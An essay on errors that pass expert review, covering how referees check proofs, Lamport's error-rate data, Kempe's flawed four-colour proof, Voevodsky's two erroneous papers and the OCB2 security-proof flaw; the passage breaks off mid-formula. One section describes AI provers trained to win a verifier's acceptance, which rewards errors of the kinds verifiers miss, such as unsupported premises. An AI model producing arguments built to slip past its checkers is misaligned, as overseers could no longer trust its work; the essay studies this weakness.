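# Errors that expert reviewers miss, and what they suggest about deceptive reasoning by AI models

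## How experts check proofs and papers

In peer review, a scholarly journal asks outside experts, called referees, to judge a manuscript before publication. Referees consider whether the work is important and correct. They catch many errors but miss others, some of which stay in the literature for decades. A surviving error is one that passes expert review and is found only later. Surviving errors matter to mathematicians and scientists because new work builds on published work. They also matter to people who train AI models, because a person or another model has to judge the proofs and reports that a model writes, and can miss errors too.

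### What a referee does in mathematics

Mathematics seems easier to check than other fields because a proof is a written argument, which a trained reader can in principle confirm without a laboratory or data. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) studied how this works in practice by interviewing 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and collecting about 100 full referee reports. Most journals ask only one referee for a full report, since checking a proof is too much work to do twice. Interviewees put the average time at eight to ten hours, though some recalled spending 50 hours on one paper. At the top journals, senior experts first give a "quick opinion" on a paper's importance, and the editors send it for a full check only if those opinions are good (Greiffenhagen, 2023).

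Few referees check a paper line by line. They look for the outline of the argument, pick out the steps they would not know how to do themselves, and work on those. One interviewee might start a 70-page paper at page 37, because they had thought about the problem before and knew the difficulty had to be there. Another, who had recently refereed a 34-page paper, read the first part carefully and simply believed the second because it was plausible. Greiffenhagen summarises similar findings by the philosopher Line Edslev Andersen, who interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees compare each result with what they already know and check in detail mainly the ones that look surprising.

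Referees get suspicious when a theorem seems too strong for the methods behind it, when a lemma (a smaller result proved on the way to the main one) doesn't fit with the rest of the field, or when the writing suddenly gets vague. These are good instincts, but they don't alert a referee to a wrong step that looks like many correct ones.

Editors know that many referees don't check proofs thoroughly. For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and got 13 replies. Eleven answered the question about proofs. Six of them wanted referees to check every proof in detail, and five wanted referees to check only some in detail. One of the six added that they were happy to find a referee who checked only some. On average, the editors guessed that 52% of referees check correctness well. The sample is small and the percentages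 are guesses, but the results are consistent with the larger set of interviews.

The problems referees find are usually gaps, meaning steps that the proof as written does not justify, whether or not anyone can repair them. Every published proof leaves out routine steps, because a complete one would be unreadable, so the referee has to decide which omissions are harmless. Often the author can simply supply the missing detail. But when Nick Katz, one of the referees of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailed Wiles a series of questions, Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw, which he later repaired with Richard Taylor. Katz had missed the flaw while following the argument in Wiles's earlier lectures on the proof, and found it once he had to account for each step.

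### What referees take on trust

A proof also relies on other papers, which a referee does not normally check. Geist and colleagues point out that many mathematicians use published theorems without examining their proofs, so a new result depends on how well referees checked the papers it cites, and the papers those cite in turn. Some proofs may be too long for mathematicians to check for themselves. Geist and colleagues quote Thomas Hales, who said he would be lucky to get through a 1,728-page proof by Frederick Almgren in a year.

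Surveys show that this reliance is common. In a survey of 118 American mathematicians by Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because a journal had published it. *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs* (Dreher and Heinze, 2018) cites that figure and reports a further survey of 243 people, many of them full professors. Only a minority insisted on checking each step themselves before accepting a theorem. The seven respondents who said they had never refereed a paper trusted journals much more than experienced referees did, but the group is too small for this to be more than suggestive.

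The author's identity also affects how experts judge a proof. Referees in mathematics usually know who wrote the paper, and several of Greiffenhagen's editors defended being less strict with authors who have a good record, since referees' time is scarce. For *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante interviewed nine mathematicians and presented identical arguments as the work of either a colleague or a student. Most accepted the colleague's version and were more critical of the student's.

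Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen report in *The role of testimony in mathematics* that many mathematicians want several experts to vouch for a proof before they use its result unchecked. They argue that each further expert makes a substantial error less likely. How much an extra expert helps depends on whether the experts miss different errors. A checker's miss rate is the share of errors of a given kind that the checker fails to notice. If three referees each have a miss rate of one half, and their lapses are independent, all three overlook an error one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½). If they all miss the same errors, perhaps because they skip the same plausible-looking lemmas, the chance stays at one half however many referees the editor adds. The habits described above would be likely to produce such a shared blind spot.

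Agreement between referees does not show that a paper is correct either. Geist and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when referees agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for one mathematics conference and averaged 0.13 across four journals and conferences in neuroscience and information science. But these figures measure agreement on whether to accept a paper, and referees who skip the same step can agree on that too.

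In empirical science the referee sees even less. The paper describes work the referee did not witness, and as one of Greiffenhagen's editors remarked, nobody goes into the lab to verify the techniques. A referee can ask whether the experiment could support the conclusion, whether the statistical test suits the data, and whether the numbers are consistent with one another, but often does not receive the raw data. Times Higher Education's *Research intelligence* recommends free tools for checking the reported results, including GRIM, which tests whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 people each give a whole-number answer, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported 3.47 cannot be right. Such a tool catches careless errors but cannot detect invented data that are arithmetically consistent. The same article includes a warning, co-written by Andersen, that people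 who introduce errors on purpose typically design them to be hard to detect.

### Local errors, global errors and false theorems

The harm a missed error does depends on which claims rely on it. We can picture a proof as a network of claims, with an arrow from each claim to the ones that use it. Suppose a theorem follows from lemmas A and B together, A rests on a result C from another paper, and the proof also includes a remark D that nothing else uses. The theorem still follows if D is false, but if C is false, the proof fails unless someone finds another way to prove A. C is a load-bearing claim, meaning that the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

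A local error damages one step of a proof, and the author can still reach the conclusion by repairing or avoiding that step. A global error invalidates the whole argument. The size of an error does not show which kind it is, since one wrong sign in a crucial inequality can invalidate a proof, while a muddled page about a point the proof does not need can be harmless. Referees cannot always tell on the spot which kind they have found. In one report in Greiffenhagen's collection, the referee writes only that the proof has a gap and that they do not know how serious it is.

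Mathematicians differ on how easily one error can bring down a proof. Michael Atiyah compared a good theorem to a building, which does not fall down because of a hole in one window, and rejected the comparison to a chain, which fails if any link breaks. SciLogs' *Leslie Lamport thinks your proofs are bad* reports his view and replies that many people who wrote wrong papers must also have thought they understood the structure. Both can be right, since Atiyah's comparison holds when several lines of argument lead to the same conclusion, and a reader who has not traced the steps does not know whether they do.

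A theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees found a serious mistake in his own paper, which the referee had missed, while reading the galley proofs for *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal. He withdrew the paper, and two years later someone else proved the same result correctly. A counterexample can expose a false theorem without anyone reading the proof, but a true theorem has no counterexamples, so the only way to discover that its proof is wrong is to read it.

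### How common such errors are

The most frequently quoted error rate for published mathematics papers is one third, from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) draws on reviews by George Bergman, a Berkeley algebraist who wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which reviews articles already in print. Bergman read the papers carefully, unlike most of its reviewers. Lamport judged that 17 of 51 Bergman reviews reported an error. By error he meant an incorrect statement that the author had believed, whether in a proof or a result, and he excluded typos and mistakes that were easy to correct. When he later looked at all 84 of Bergman's reviews, he found that 28 reported an error, also one third.

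| Bergman's reviews | Papers | With an error | With a false result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 51 | 17 | 8 |
| All | 84 | 28 | 11 |

About one paper in eight had a false result, which is much less alarming than one in three. Two of the eight false results in the first batch came from relying on other papers in which Bergman had also found errors.

For years Lamport overstated this figure, telling audiences that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, and SciLogs repeated the claim from one of his talks. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, apologised and corrected the claim to say that a third contain incorrect proofs or theorems. But Lamport (2022), in *Making Math More Rigorous*, again applies the third to "all published, refereed math papers". The data cannot support this, because they come from one reviewer in one field, ring theory, and the papers were not chosen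 at random. Even a random sample of 84 papers would only narrow the true rate to between roughly 24% and 44%.

Lamport acknowledges most of this. He takes some comfort from having reached the same total twice, about 25 years apart, but he says he could not decide about one review and classed it as error-free to match the earlier number. The match is therefore not evidence that his judgement was consistent, although counting that review the other way would hardly change the rate, giving 18 of 51 instead of 17. The count shows that a careful reader found errors in a substantial share of papers that referees had passed, but it is a weak estimate for mathematics as a whole.

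*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) covers far more material. Its automated scan of over 37,000 papers also flagged errors in seven works by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. The scan's size solves the sampling problem, but its error count includes correct steps flagged by mistake and leaves out any errors the scan missed.

All such figures have a selection problem, because anyone studying surviving errors can study only the ones that somebody eventually found. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein keeps a list of them. In *Proof errors*, he complains that Wikipedia's equivalent relies on old examples and so gives the impression that the problem has gone away, and he says that his own list is incomplete too. Such lists miss some kinds of error more than others. People usually discover mistakes when they try to use a result, so an error in a paper that nobody uses can go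 unnoticed indefinitely. False theorems are probably over-represented compared with bad proofs of true ones, for the reason given above.

Many of Greiffenhagen's editors found this tolerable because they believed that errors in important papers come out quickly. One counterexample on Bernstein's list is a theorem in abstract algebra that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961. Many people came to know and use it, but it was 2002 before Amnon Neeman described a case in which it fails. Researchers can avoid the selection problem by running experiments with errors deliberately planted in a text, because they know how many there are to find.

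### Machine checking, and arguments built to convince

Formalization means rewriting a proof in a language, such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step, so none can be skipped. The person or AI model doing the rewriting has to spell out every definition and hypothesis. The program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what is already there, regardless of how plausible it looks or who wrote it. A human still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original theorem, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of a different statement. Bernstein's newest entry, from October 2026, comes from this kind of work. It covers the company Axiom Math's counterexamples to more than 30 published claims about the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

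Computer scientists call the side that offers an argument the prover and the side that judges it the verifier. These can be an author and a referee, a language model and the Lean checker, or two language models. In adversarial training, developers reward a prover for getting wrong answers past the verifier, usually so they can then train the verifier on the arguments that fooled it.

Refereeing developed around authors who make honest mistakes. None of the people Greiffenhagen interviewed suggested that authors leave gaps on purpose. They assumed that an author who makes a mistake cannot see it, which is fair for most mathematicians but not for a prover whose reward depends on acceptance. Deceptive reasoning here means an argument shaped, by intent or by training, to win acceptance whether or not it is correct. The prover need not want anything or know that the argument is wrong. If training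 rewards whatever the verifier accepts, it also rewards the kinds of error that the verifier tends to miss, and those errors become more frequent.

The number of errors that a referee misses depends on what kind they are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a referee misses 10% of slips in calculation and 60% of unsupported premises, which are non-trivial claims that the author uses as if they were known, with no proof or valid citation. If an honest author makes five errors of each kind, the referee will miss an average of 3.5 (0.5 + 3). If training has pushed a prover towards unsupported premises and all ten of its errors are of that kind, the same referee will miss an average of six.

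## A missed case: Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Countries that touch only at a corner do not count as neighbours, and each country has to be in one piece. The question dates from 1852, when Francis Guthrie noticed that he needed only four colours for the counties of England. In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, published a proof. It was accepted for eleven years, even though it had a missed case, meaning a possibility that a proof by cases should have covered but did not.

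### Kempe's argument

Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, sets out the argument in modern terms. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Every map with fewer countries then needs at most four. Kempe's plan was to remove one country, X, colour the rest with four colours, then put X back and give it one of the four colours. If this always works, there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that needs five.

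The plan needs a country X with few neighbours. Arthur Cayley, Kempe's former teacher, had shown that it is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every meeting point. Let C be the number of countries, P the number of meeting points and E the number of borders. Euler's formula gives C + P = E + 2. Three borders end at each meeting point and each border has two ends, so 3P = 2E. Together these equations give 6C = 2E + 12. Counting the borders country by country counts each one twice, for a total of 2E. If every country had six or more borders, this total would be at least 6C, which is impossible because 6C is larger than 2E by 12. So some country has at most five neighbours, and Kempe could choose it as X.

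If X has three neighbours or fewer, it can take a colour that none of them uses. If X has four or five neighbours and they use all four colours, Kempe has to change the colouring so that the neighbours use only three.

He did this with what are now called Kempe chains. For example, the red–blue chain from a red country consists of every country that a traveller could reach from it while entering only red and blue countries. Swapping red and blue along the whole chain leaves a valid colouring because, as MathWorld's *Kempe Chain* explains, any country that borders the chain must have some other colour, or it would belong to the chain.

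Suppose X has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in clockwise order. If the red–blue chain from the red neighbour does not reach the blue one, swapping the colours along it turns the red neighbour blue, and X can be red. If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it forms a closed loop with X, and the green and yellow neighbours are on opposite sides of the loop. A green–yellow chain cannot cross a loop of red and blue countries, so a swap starting from the green neighbour turns it yellow without affecting the yellow neighbour, and X can be green. One swap is enough in either case, and this part of the proof is correct.

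With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Number the neighbours 1 to 5 clockwise and suppose they are green, red, green, blue and yellow. If no red–blue chain links 2 to 4, or no red–yellow chain links 2 to 5, a single swap works as before. If both chains exist, the red–blue chain and X form a loop that separates 3 from 5, so a green–yellow swap from 3 can turn it yellow without changing 5. The red–yellow chain and X form another loop, which separates 1 from 4, so a green–blue swap from 1 can turn it blue without changing 4. Kempe made both swaps, expecting them to leave X with no green neighbour.

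Each of these swaps is valid on its own. But Kempe showed only that both loops exist in the original colouring, and the first swap can recolour a country in the loop that the second swap relies on.

### Nine countries where the method fails

Heawood's original example has 25 countries. A much smaller one is the Fritsch graph, which Rudolf and Gerda Fritsch published in 1998. It has nine dots, one for each country, and a line between two dots means that those countries share a border. It can be drawn with X in the middle and 1 to 5 clockwise around it. Dot 6 goes outside 1, dot 7 outside 3, and dot 8 outside the line from 4 to 5. The table shows which dots to join, and the line from 6 to 7 goes around the outside of 2.

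| Country | Neighbours | Start | After swap from 1 | After swap from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, 2, 5, 6 | green | **blue** | blue |
| 2 | X, 1, 3, 6, 7 | red | red | red |
| 3 | X, 2, 4, 7 | green | green | **yellow** |
| 4 | X, 3, 5, 7, 8 | blue | blue | blue |
| 5 | X, 1, 4, 6, 8 | yellow | yellow | **green** |
| 6 | 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 | blue | **green** | **yellow** |
| 7 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | yellow | yellow | **green** |
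| 8 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | red | red | red |

At the start, the red–blue chain runs 2–6–8–4 and the red–yellow chain runs 2–7–8–5. The green–blue chain from 1 contains only 1 and 6, so swapping its colours turns 1 blue and 6 green. No two neighbours then have the same colour, and the swap has done what Kempe wanted.

But 6 was part of the red–blue chain that separated 3 from 5. Now that 6 is green, that chain is broken, and the green–yellow chain from 3 reaches 5 along 3–7–6–5. When we swap those colours, 3 turns yellow as planned, but 5 turns green. X is now surrounded by blue, red, yellow, blue and green, so there is still no colour for it.

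Starting with the swap from 3 does not help here, because 7 turns green and the green–blue chain from 1 then reaches 4. Making both swaps at once on the original chains also fails, because 6 and 7 share a border and both turn green. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) describes this last form of the flaw, in which two adjacent vertices end up with the same colour.

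Kempe's method fails on this map, but the theorem still holds for it. The map is easy to colour with four colours: 1, 3 and 8 can be green, 2 and 5 blue, 4 and 6 yellow, and 7 and X red.

The trouble comes from country 8, where the two chains cross. They can meet only in red countries, since red is the only colour they share. If country 2 is the only place they meet, the first swap stays on its own side of both loops and the second works as Kempe intended. A quick sketch would probably show two separate loops, and anyone checking the argument against it would find nothing wrong.

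### How often it fails

Testing the method on small maps would not have exposed the mistake. In *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?*, Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues (2009) report an earlier result that the method always succeeds on graphs with eight vertices or fewer. According to MathWorld's *Soifer Graph*, the smallest graph on which it can fail is the Fritsch graph with one line removed. The line from 4 to 5 can be the one removed, since the steps above never use it.

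Even on these two graphs the method usually works. Five groups in Gethner's team programmed it independently and ran it on all 362,880 numberings of the nine vertices, because the numbering decides the order in which the program colours them. Average failure rates ranged from 3.6% to 14.1% on the Fritsch graph and from 0.5% to 1.8% on the Soifer graph. The groups had expected identical figures, and attributed the variation to differences in their programs and in how they calculated the rates. For example, one group tried the two swaps in only one order, and on some colourings of the Fritsch graph only one of the two orders works.

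The method can also fail on ordinary maps. Gethner and colleagues pass on a report from the mathematician Stan Wagon about a map of the 48 contiguous United States, with Lake Michigan and the surrounding ocean added as regions. For one numbering of the regions, the method gets stuck at Illinois.

Kempe's method may work with more swaps. When Gethner's team let the program continue with randomly chosen swaps, it coloured all ten test graphs in every run. Most of the impasses needed eleven swaps or fewer, but a graph that Alfred Errera published in 1921 needed up to 73. *Intensive use of computing resources* concludes from Errera's graph that the proof cannot be fixed. That is true of the two-swap argument, but in 2009 nobody knew whether some longer sequence of swaps always succeeds.

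### Eleven years, and what Heawood rescued

Kempe's proof had capable readers. *Arthur Cayley FRS and the four-colour map problem* (Crilly, 2005) notes that Cayley encouraged him to publish it. The proof appeared in the *American Journal of Mathematics*, and MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* records that William Story read it before publication and made some simplifications. Story then presented it to a scientific society at Johns Hopkins University, where the audience included the logician Charles Peirce, who had worked on the problem himself. Kempe later published two improved versions, so he returned to the argument at least twice without seeing the mistake.

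The Edinburgh physicist Peter Guthrie Tait became interested in one of those versions and offered his own proof in 1880. He showed that the theorem is equivalent to a statement about colouring borders with three colours so that no two of the same colour meet. The equivalence is correct and mathematicians still use it, but the rest of the proof was unsound. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that this proof also stood for eleven years. Julius Petersen exposed the flaw in 1891.

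Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published his refutation of Kempe's proof in 1890. He described his aim as "rather destructive than constructive", and said there was a defect in the "now apparently recognised proof". *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out that his map was a counterexample to the five-neighbour step, not to the theorem. Kempe himself reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said that he could not correct it. In 1896 the Belgian mathematician Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin found the same flaw, apparently without knowing of Heawood's paper.

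Without the five-neighbour step, Kempe had no proof that four colours are enough, but Heawood saw that the rest of the argument proves that five are enough. With five colours available, X is a problem only if it has five neighbours of five different colours, say red, green, blue, yellow and purple in clockwise order. Either the red–blue chain from the red neighbour doesn't reach the blue neighbour, or it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. In both cases one swap is enough, as with four neighbours, so the argument doesn't need the second swap, which is where Kempe's proof went wrong.

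Kempe's outline also survived. He had listed four kinds of country, those with two, three, four or five borders, and every map must contain at least one of these kinds. He had correctly shown that the first three cannot appear in a smallest counterexample. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 by replacing the country with five borders with a much longer list of larger arrangements. A computer took about 1,200 hours to check 1,834 of them. Their proof also had some fairly minor errors, which they corrected in a book in 1989.

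Mathematicians are still improving on earlier proofs of the theorem. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue et al., 2026) gives a proof that also yields a much faster way to colour large maps. For every arrangement of countries the proof uses, any colouring of the surrounding countries can be extended to the countries inside, if necessary after a series of Kempe's swaps.

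### Why readers passed it

The histories by Wilson and MacTutor show that mathematicians accepted the proof, but they do not record how Story or anyone else checked it. Some explanations for why mathematicians missed the error therefore have more evidence than others.

Kempe's conclusion was true and people were ready to believe it, both of which are well documented. Kempe wrote, in a passage that Big Think quotes, that "the experience of the map-makers has not deceived them". No reader could have refuted him by finding a map that needs five colours, because no such map exists. Readers may have been less careful as a result. This is an inference, but a plausible one, since the referees described earlier check surprising results more closely than expected ones.

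The computer experiments also show that Kempe's method works on every small map and on most attempts at slightly larger ones. We do not know whether any reader in the 1880s tried it on a map, but one who did would very likely have seen it succeed. Testing the theorem would have been even less informative than testing the method, because a reader who just colours a map with four colours never uses the faulty step.

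Most of the proof was sound, and Wilson calls it "a very good incorrect proof" (quoted in Geoawesome's *Why 19th century mathematicians were obsessed with coloring maps*). The proof's quality or Cayley's support for Kempe could have made readers more trusting, but there is no direct evidence that either did.

Readers most likely missed the error because of the argument's structure, though this is also partly an inference. Wilson writes that Kempe believed he had finished because his two swaps dealt with every case. Theorem of the Day, a website that explains well-known theorems, notes that the cases for five neighbours, like those for four, do not overlap and together cover everything. Kempe's list of starting colourings is complete, because either at least one of the two chains is absent or both are present, so a reader who checked the list would find no case missing.

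The missed case lies inside the last of these, where both chains are present and cross, so that one swap undoes the condition for the other. Checking each swap separately does not reveal the error, because each is valid in the colouring for which Kempe justified it. A reader has to make the first swap and then check whether 3 and 5 are still separated in the new colouring. Readers may have checked the swaps one at a time, which would explain how Story could work through the proof closely enough to simplify it and still miss the error.

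## Lemmas accepted on trust: Voevodsky's two papers

Unlike Kempe's readers, who had his whole argument in front of them, readers of a modern proof often take lemmas from other papers on trust. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, twice had to accept that an important paper he had written years earlier contained a serious error. He described both cases in *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014), a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study, and again that summer in an essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*.

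### A lemma that study groups used for years

Voevodsky worked on motivic cohomology, which attaches algebraic invariants to varieties (the solution sets of polynomial equations), much as topologists attach invariants to ordinary spaces. Early in the field's history, in 1986, Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking paper. Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its Lemma 1.1, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. A new proof, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, did not become public until 1993.

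Suslin, Eric Friedlander and Voevodsky avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a different paper, "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", which Voevodsky had written in 1992–93. It is about rules that assign an algebraic object to every smooth variety. Such a rule is homotopy invariant if the object stays the same when we multiply the variety by a line, as when a circle becomes a cylinder. Cohomology is a standard procedure for extracting more information from a rule of this kind. Voevodsky's main theorem was that, under certain conditions, applying cohomology to a homotopy-invariant rule produces new rules that are also homotopy invariant, so the same methods apply to them.

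From 1993 several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, and none of them noticed a mistake. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured at the Institute for Advanced Study while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save the lemma as stated. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma, which was enough for all the applications, and published a corrected argument in 2006. The Institute's *Publications* page for Voevodsky lists the faulty lemma as 4.22 in the preprint and 4.23 in a book from 2000, so it appeared in print at about the time he found the mistake.

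Voevodsky said that the story scared him, and he did not think it was an accident. He said that a technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" when it is hard to check, comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct.

Voevodsky was by then urging mathematicians to let computers check their proofs, and his account supports that case. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be* quotes him as saying that an error had been "just like a little present for me". He also doesn't report how the seminars read the paper. But his diagnosis agrees with what referees told Greiffenhagen about concentrating on unfamiliar steps, and with the editors who defended being less strict with authors who have a good record.

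The number of readers also supports this explanation. If the groups' lapses had been independent, one of the groups would probably have caught the mistake. Since none did, either the mistake was very hard to see or the groups all missed it for the same reason, the simplest being that none of them checked that step.

### A theorem with a published counterexample

In Voevodsky's other flawed paper, written with Mikhail Kapranov, the main theorem itself was false. The theorem concerned Alexander Grothendieck's idea for describing spaces algebraically. A space has points, paths between points, deformations of one path into another, deformations of those deformations, and so on without end. Together they form an ∞-groupoid, a structure whose elements we can combine and undo. Grothendieck proposed that this structure captures the space's homotopy type, meaning everything about the space that survives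 stretching and squeezing.

In a space, the laws for combining paths hold only up to deformation. Standing still for a while and then following a path is not quite the same as following the path, though we can deform one into the other. In a strict ∞-groupoid such laws hold exactly, which makes the algebra much easier. In 1990 Kapranov and Voevodsky announced a proof that strict ∞-groupoids can represent every homotopy type, and they set it out in full in 1991. They relaxed only the requirement on inverses, which they allowed to hold up to deformation.

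In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper arguing that this could not be true. Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, used the surface of an ordinary sphere as his counterexample. Take two deformations, *a* and *b*, that each begin and end with the path that stays at one point. We can carry them out one after the other, written *a* · *b*, or side by side, written *a* ∗ *b*. One law of strict structures, the interchange rule, says that

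(*a* ∗ *b*) · (*c* ∗ *d*) = (*a* · *c*) ∗ (*b* · *d*).

Let *e* be the deformation that does nothing. Since *e* is an exact identity for both operations, we can insert it wherever we like:

*a* · *b* = (*a* ∗ *e*) · (*e* ∗ *b*) = (*a* · *e*) ∗ (*e* · *b*) = *a* ∗ *b*

*a* · *b* = (*e* ∗ *a*) · (*b* ∗ *e*) = (*e* · *b*) ∗ (*a* · *e*) = *b* ∗ *a*

So the two operations are the same, and the order of *a* and *b* doesn't matter. On a real sphere we can deform *a* · *b* into *b* · *a*, but that deformation carries three-dimensional information about the sphere that a strict structure cannot record. Simpson showed that a strict structure matching the sphere up to dimension three would give the sphere a nonzero cohomology class in dimension three, where it has none.

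### Why the counterexample did not settle the matter

Voevodsky remained sure that he and Kapranov were right until the autumn of 2013, fifteen years after Simpson's paper gave a correct counterexample to their theorem. They had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply.

This was more reasonable than it sounds. Simpson wrote that the basic phenomenon was already well known, but the earlier negative results did not directly contradict the theorem. Some required exact inverses, and another assumed a particular way of turning the algebraic structure back into a space. Simpson's new result covered every reasonable way of doing so, including the one Kapranov and Voevodsky used.

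Voevodsky showed that if two of their propositions are true, then a corollary in the same paper is false, but he did not say which step of their proof was wrong. He remarked that their argument was unclear about identity elements. His own calculation depends on exact identities, which may be why the authors thought they were safe, although he did not say so.

Voevodsky gave two reasons for what he called an "outrageous situation". First, Simpson had not located the mistake, so it was unclear whether the error was in the original paper or in the counterexample. Second, Kapranov and Voevodsky both had established reputations by 1998. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody challenged them about it.

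At least some specialists considered the matter settled a year before Voevodsky changed his mind. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) treats Simpson's result as established and adds another argument for it. People who knew the field therefore had reason to distrust the 1991 paper, but anyone who came across it on its own would have seen a theorem with a proof.

Finding the mistake took longer still. Simon Henry examined the proof in an appendix to *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017). Kapranov and Voevodsky had used pasting diagrams, which show how arrows of different dimensions fit together, and had allowed only diagrams without loops. Henry gives two allowed diagrams that form a loop when glued along their common boundary. The proof of Lemma 3.4 seems to assume that this never happens. He also thinks the lemma is false for a simpler reason. It implies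 that every arrow we can build from the original object corresponds to a single cell of that object, but when the object consists of two arrows end to end, no single cell represents their composite. Henry says only that these "might be" the problems, and the Institute's list describes the error as "probably" in Lemma 3.4.

Simpson conjectured that the argument would work if identities, like inverses, had to hold only up to deformation. In *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture*, Henry (2018) proved a version of this by following the original strategy with a better class of diagrams. He had to restrict which combinations of arrows are allowed, and he left the more general version open.

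In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) distinguishes flawed proofs that mathematicians could correct because the plan was robust from accepted proofs that turned out to be fundamentally wrong. The paper on presheaves fits the first description well. The ∞-groupoids paper partly fits both, since its theorem is false but its plan led to a true theorem.

### A true lemma in the wrong place

A lemma is a claim that a conclusion follows if certain conditions hold. Voevodsky's key lemma on presheaves was false, so using it more carefully would not have helped. But a proof can also go wrong when the author applies a true lemma where one of its conditions does not hold. For example, if *a* × *c* = *b* × *c* and *c* is not zero, then *a* = *b*. Someone who forgets that *c* cannot be zero can start from 1 × 0 = 2 × 0 and conclude that 1 = 2.

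A reader can find a false lemma by checking its proof or looking for a counterexample. Neither method will expose a misapplied lemma, because the lemma is true and its proof is sound. The reader has to check that every condition of the lemma holds where the author uses it. Kempe's second swap was a misapplication of this kind, because it relied on a loop that the first swap could break.

The security proof for the encryption standard OCB2 contained a misapplied result for fourteen years. OCB2 hides the content of a message and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway presented it with the proof in 2004, and it became part of an international (ISO) standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) reports that researchers had studied it extensively and widely believed it to be secure because of its proofs. The paper then shows that an attacker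 could forge messages.

OCB2 works with a block cipher, such as AES, which uses a secret key to scramble blocks of a fixed size. If it scrambled every block in the same way, identical blocks would look identical after encryption. A component called XEX\* therefore turns the block cipher into a tweakable one, which scrambles each block differently according to its position. In slides on the flaw, Minematsu divides the 2004 proof into three steps:

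1. OCB2 is the same as a more general scheme running on XEX\*.
2. XEX\* is a secure tweakable cipher.
3. The general scheme is secure if it runs on an ideal tweakable cipher.

The conclusion seems to follow. Let ε₁ be the greatest advantage an attacker can have in telling XEX\* apart from an ideal cipher, and ε₂ the greatest chance of breaking the general scheme when it runs on an ideal cipher. The chance of breaking OCB2 is then at most ε₁ + ε₂, and according to the proof, both numbers are tiny.

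However, step 2 proves that ε₁ is tiny only under certain conditions. One condition is that the same mask never appears in both versions of XEX\*. Both versions combine a block with a secret mask before encrypting it, but only one applies the mask again afterwards. OCB2 applies the mask once for the last block of a message and twice for the blocks before it. This causes no conflict within a single message. But the receiver also has to process messages that an attacker has made up, which may have a different length, and a position that is last in one message can be in the middle of another. The same mask then appears in both versions, so step 2 no longer limits ε₁ and the sum no longer limits anything.

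A reviewer could have checked each of the three steps and found it correct. The error is between steps 2 and 3, where the proof treats "secure under these conditions" as "secure". Anyone who remembered the XEX\* result but not its conditions would have seen nothing wrong.

A wrong proof of a true theorem may do little harm, as with Kempe. An error is riskier in the proof of a security theorem, because the theorem covers every possible attacker. One attack makes it false, and people have a reason to look for one. The first attacks on OCB2 affected only its protection against forgery. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) extended them to show that an attacker could also recover the contents of messages. It also proposed repairs and proved them secure. ISO removed OCB2 from its standards that year. OCB2's predecessor, OCB1, and its successor, OCB3, do not have this flaw.

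Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying", although he noted that Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years. The proof for OCB3 later turned out to have a smaller problem of a similar kind, which *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* traces to an implicit condition. A nonce is a number that the sender must not use twice. If the nonces are too short, even users who follow the rules can lose all protection until they change the key.

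### Roby's misquoted theorem

In 1965 Norbert Roby published a proof that relied on a theorem of his own, which was true, but he quoted it incorrectly. The subject was divided powers, which are substitutes for the expression *x*ⁿ/*n*!. Mathematicians need this expression in number systems that do not allow division by *n*!. In arithmetic modulo 5, for example, 5! equals 0. A divided power structure supplies functions γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on that obey the same rules as *x*ⁿ/*n*! would, such as

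γₘ(*x*) · γₙ(*x*) = ((*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!)) · γₘ₊ₙ(*x*).

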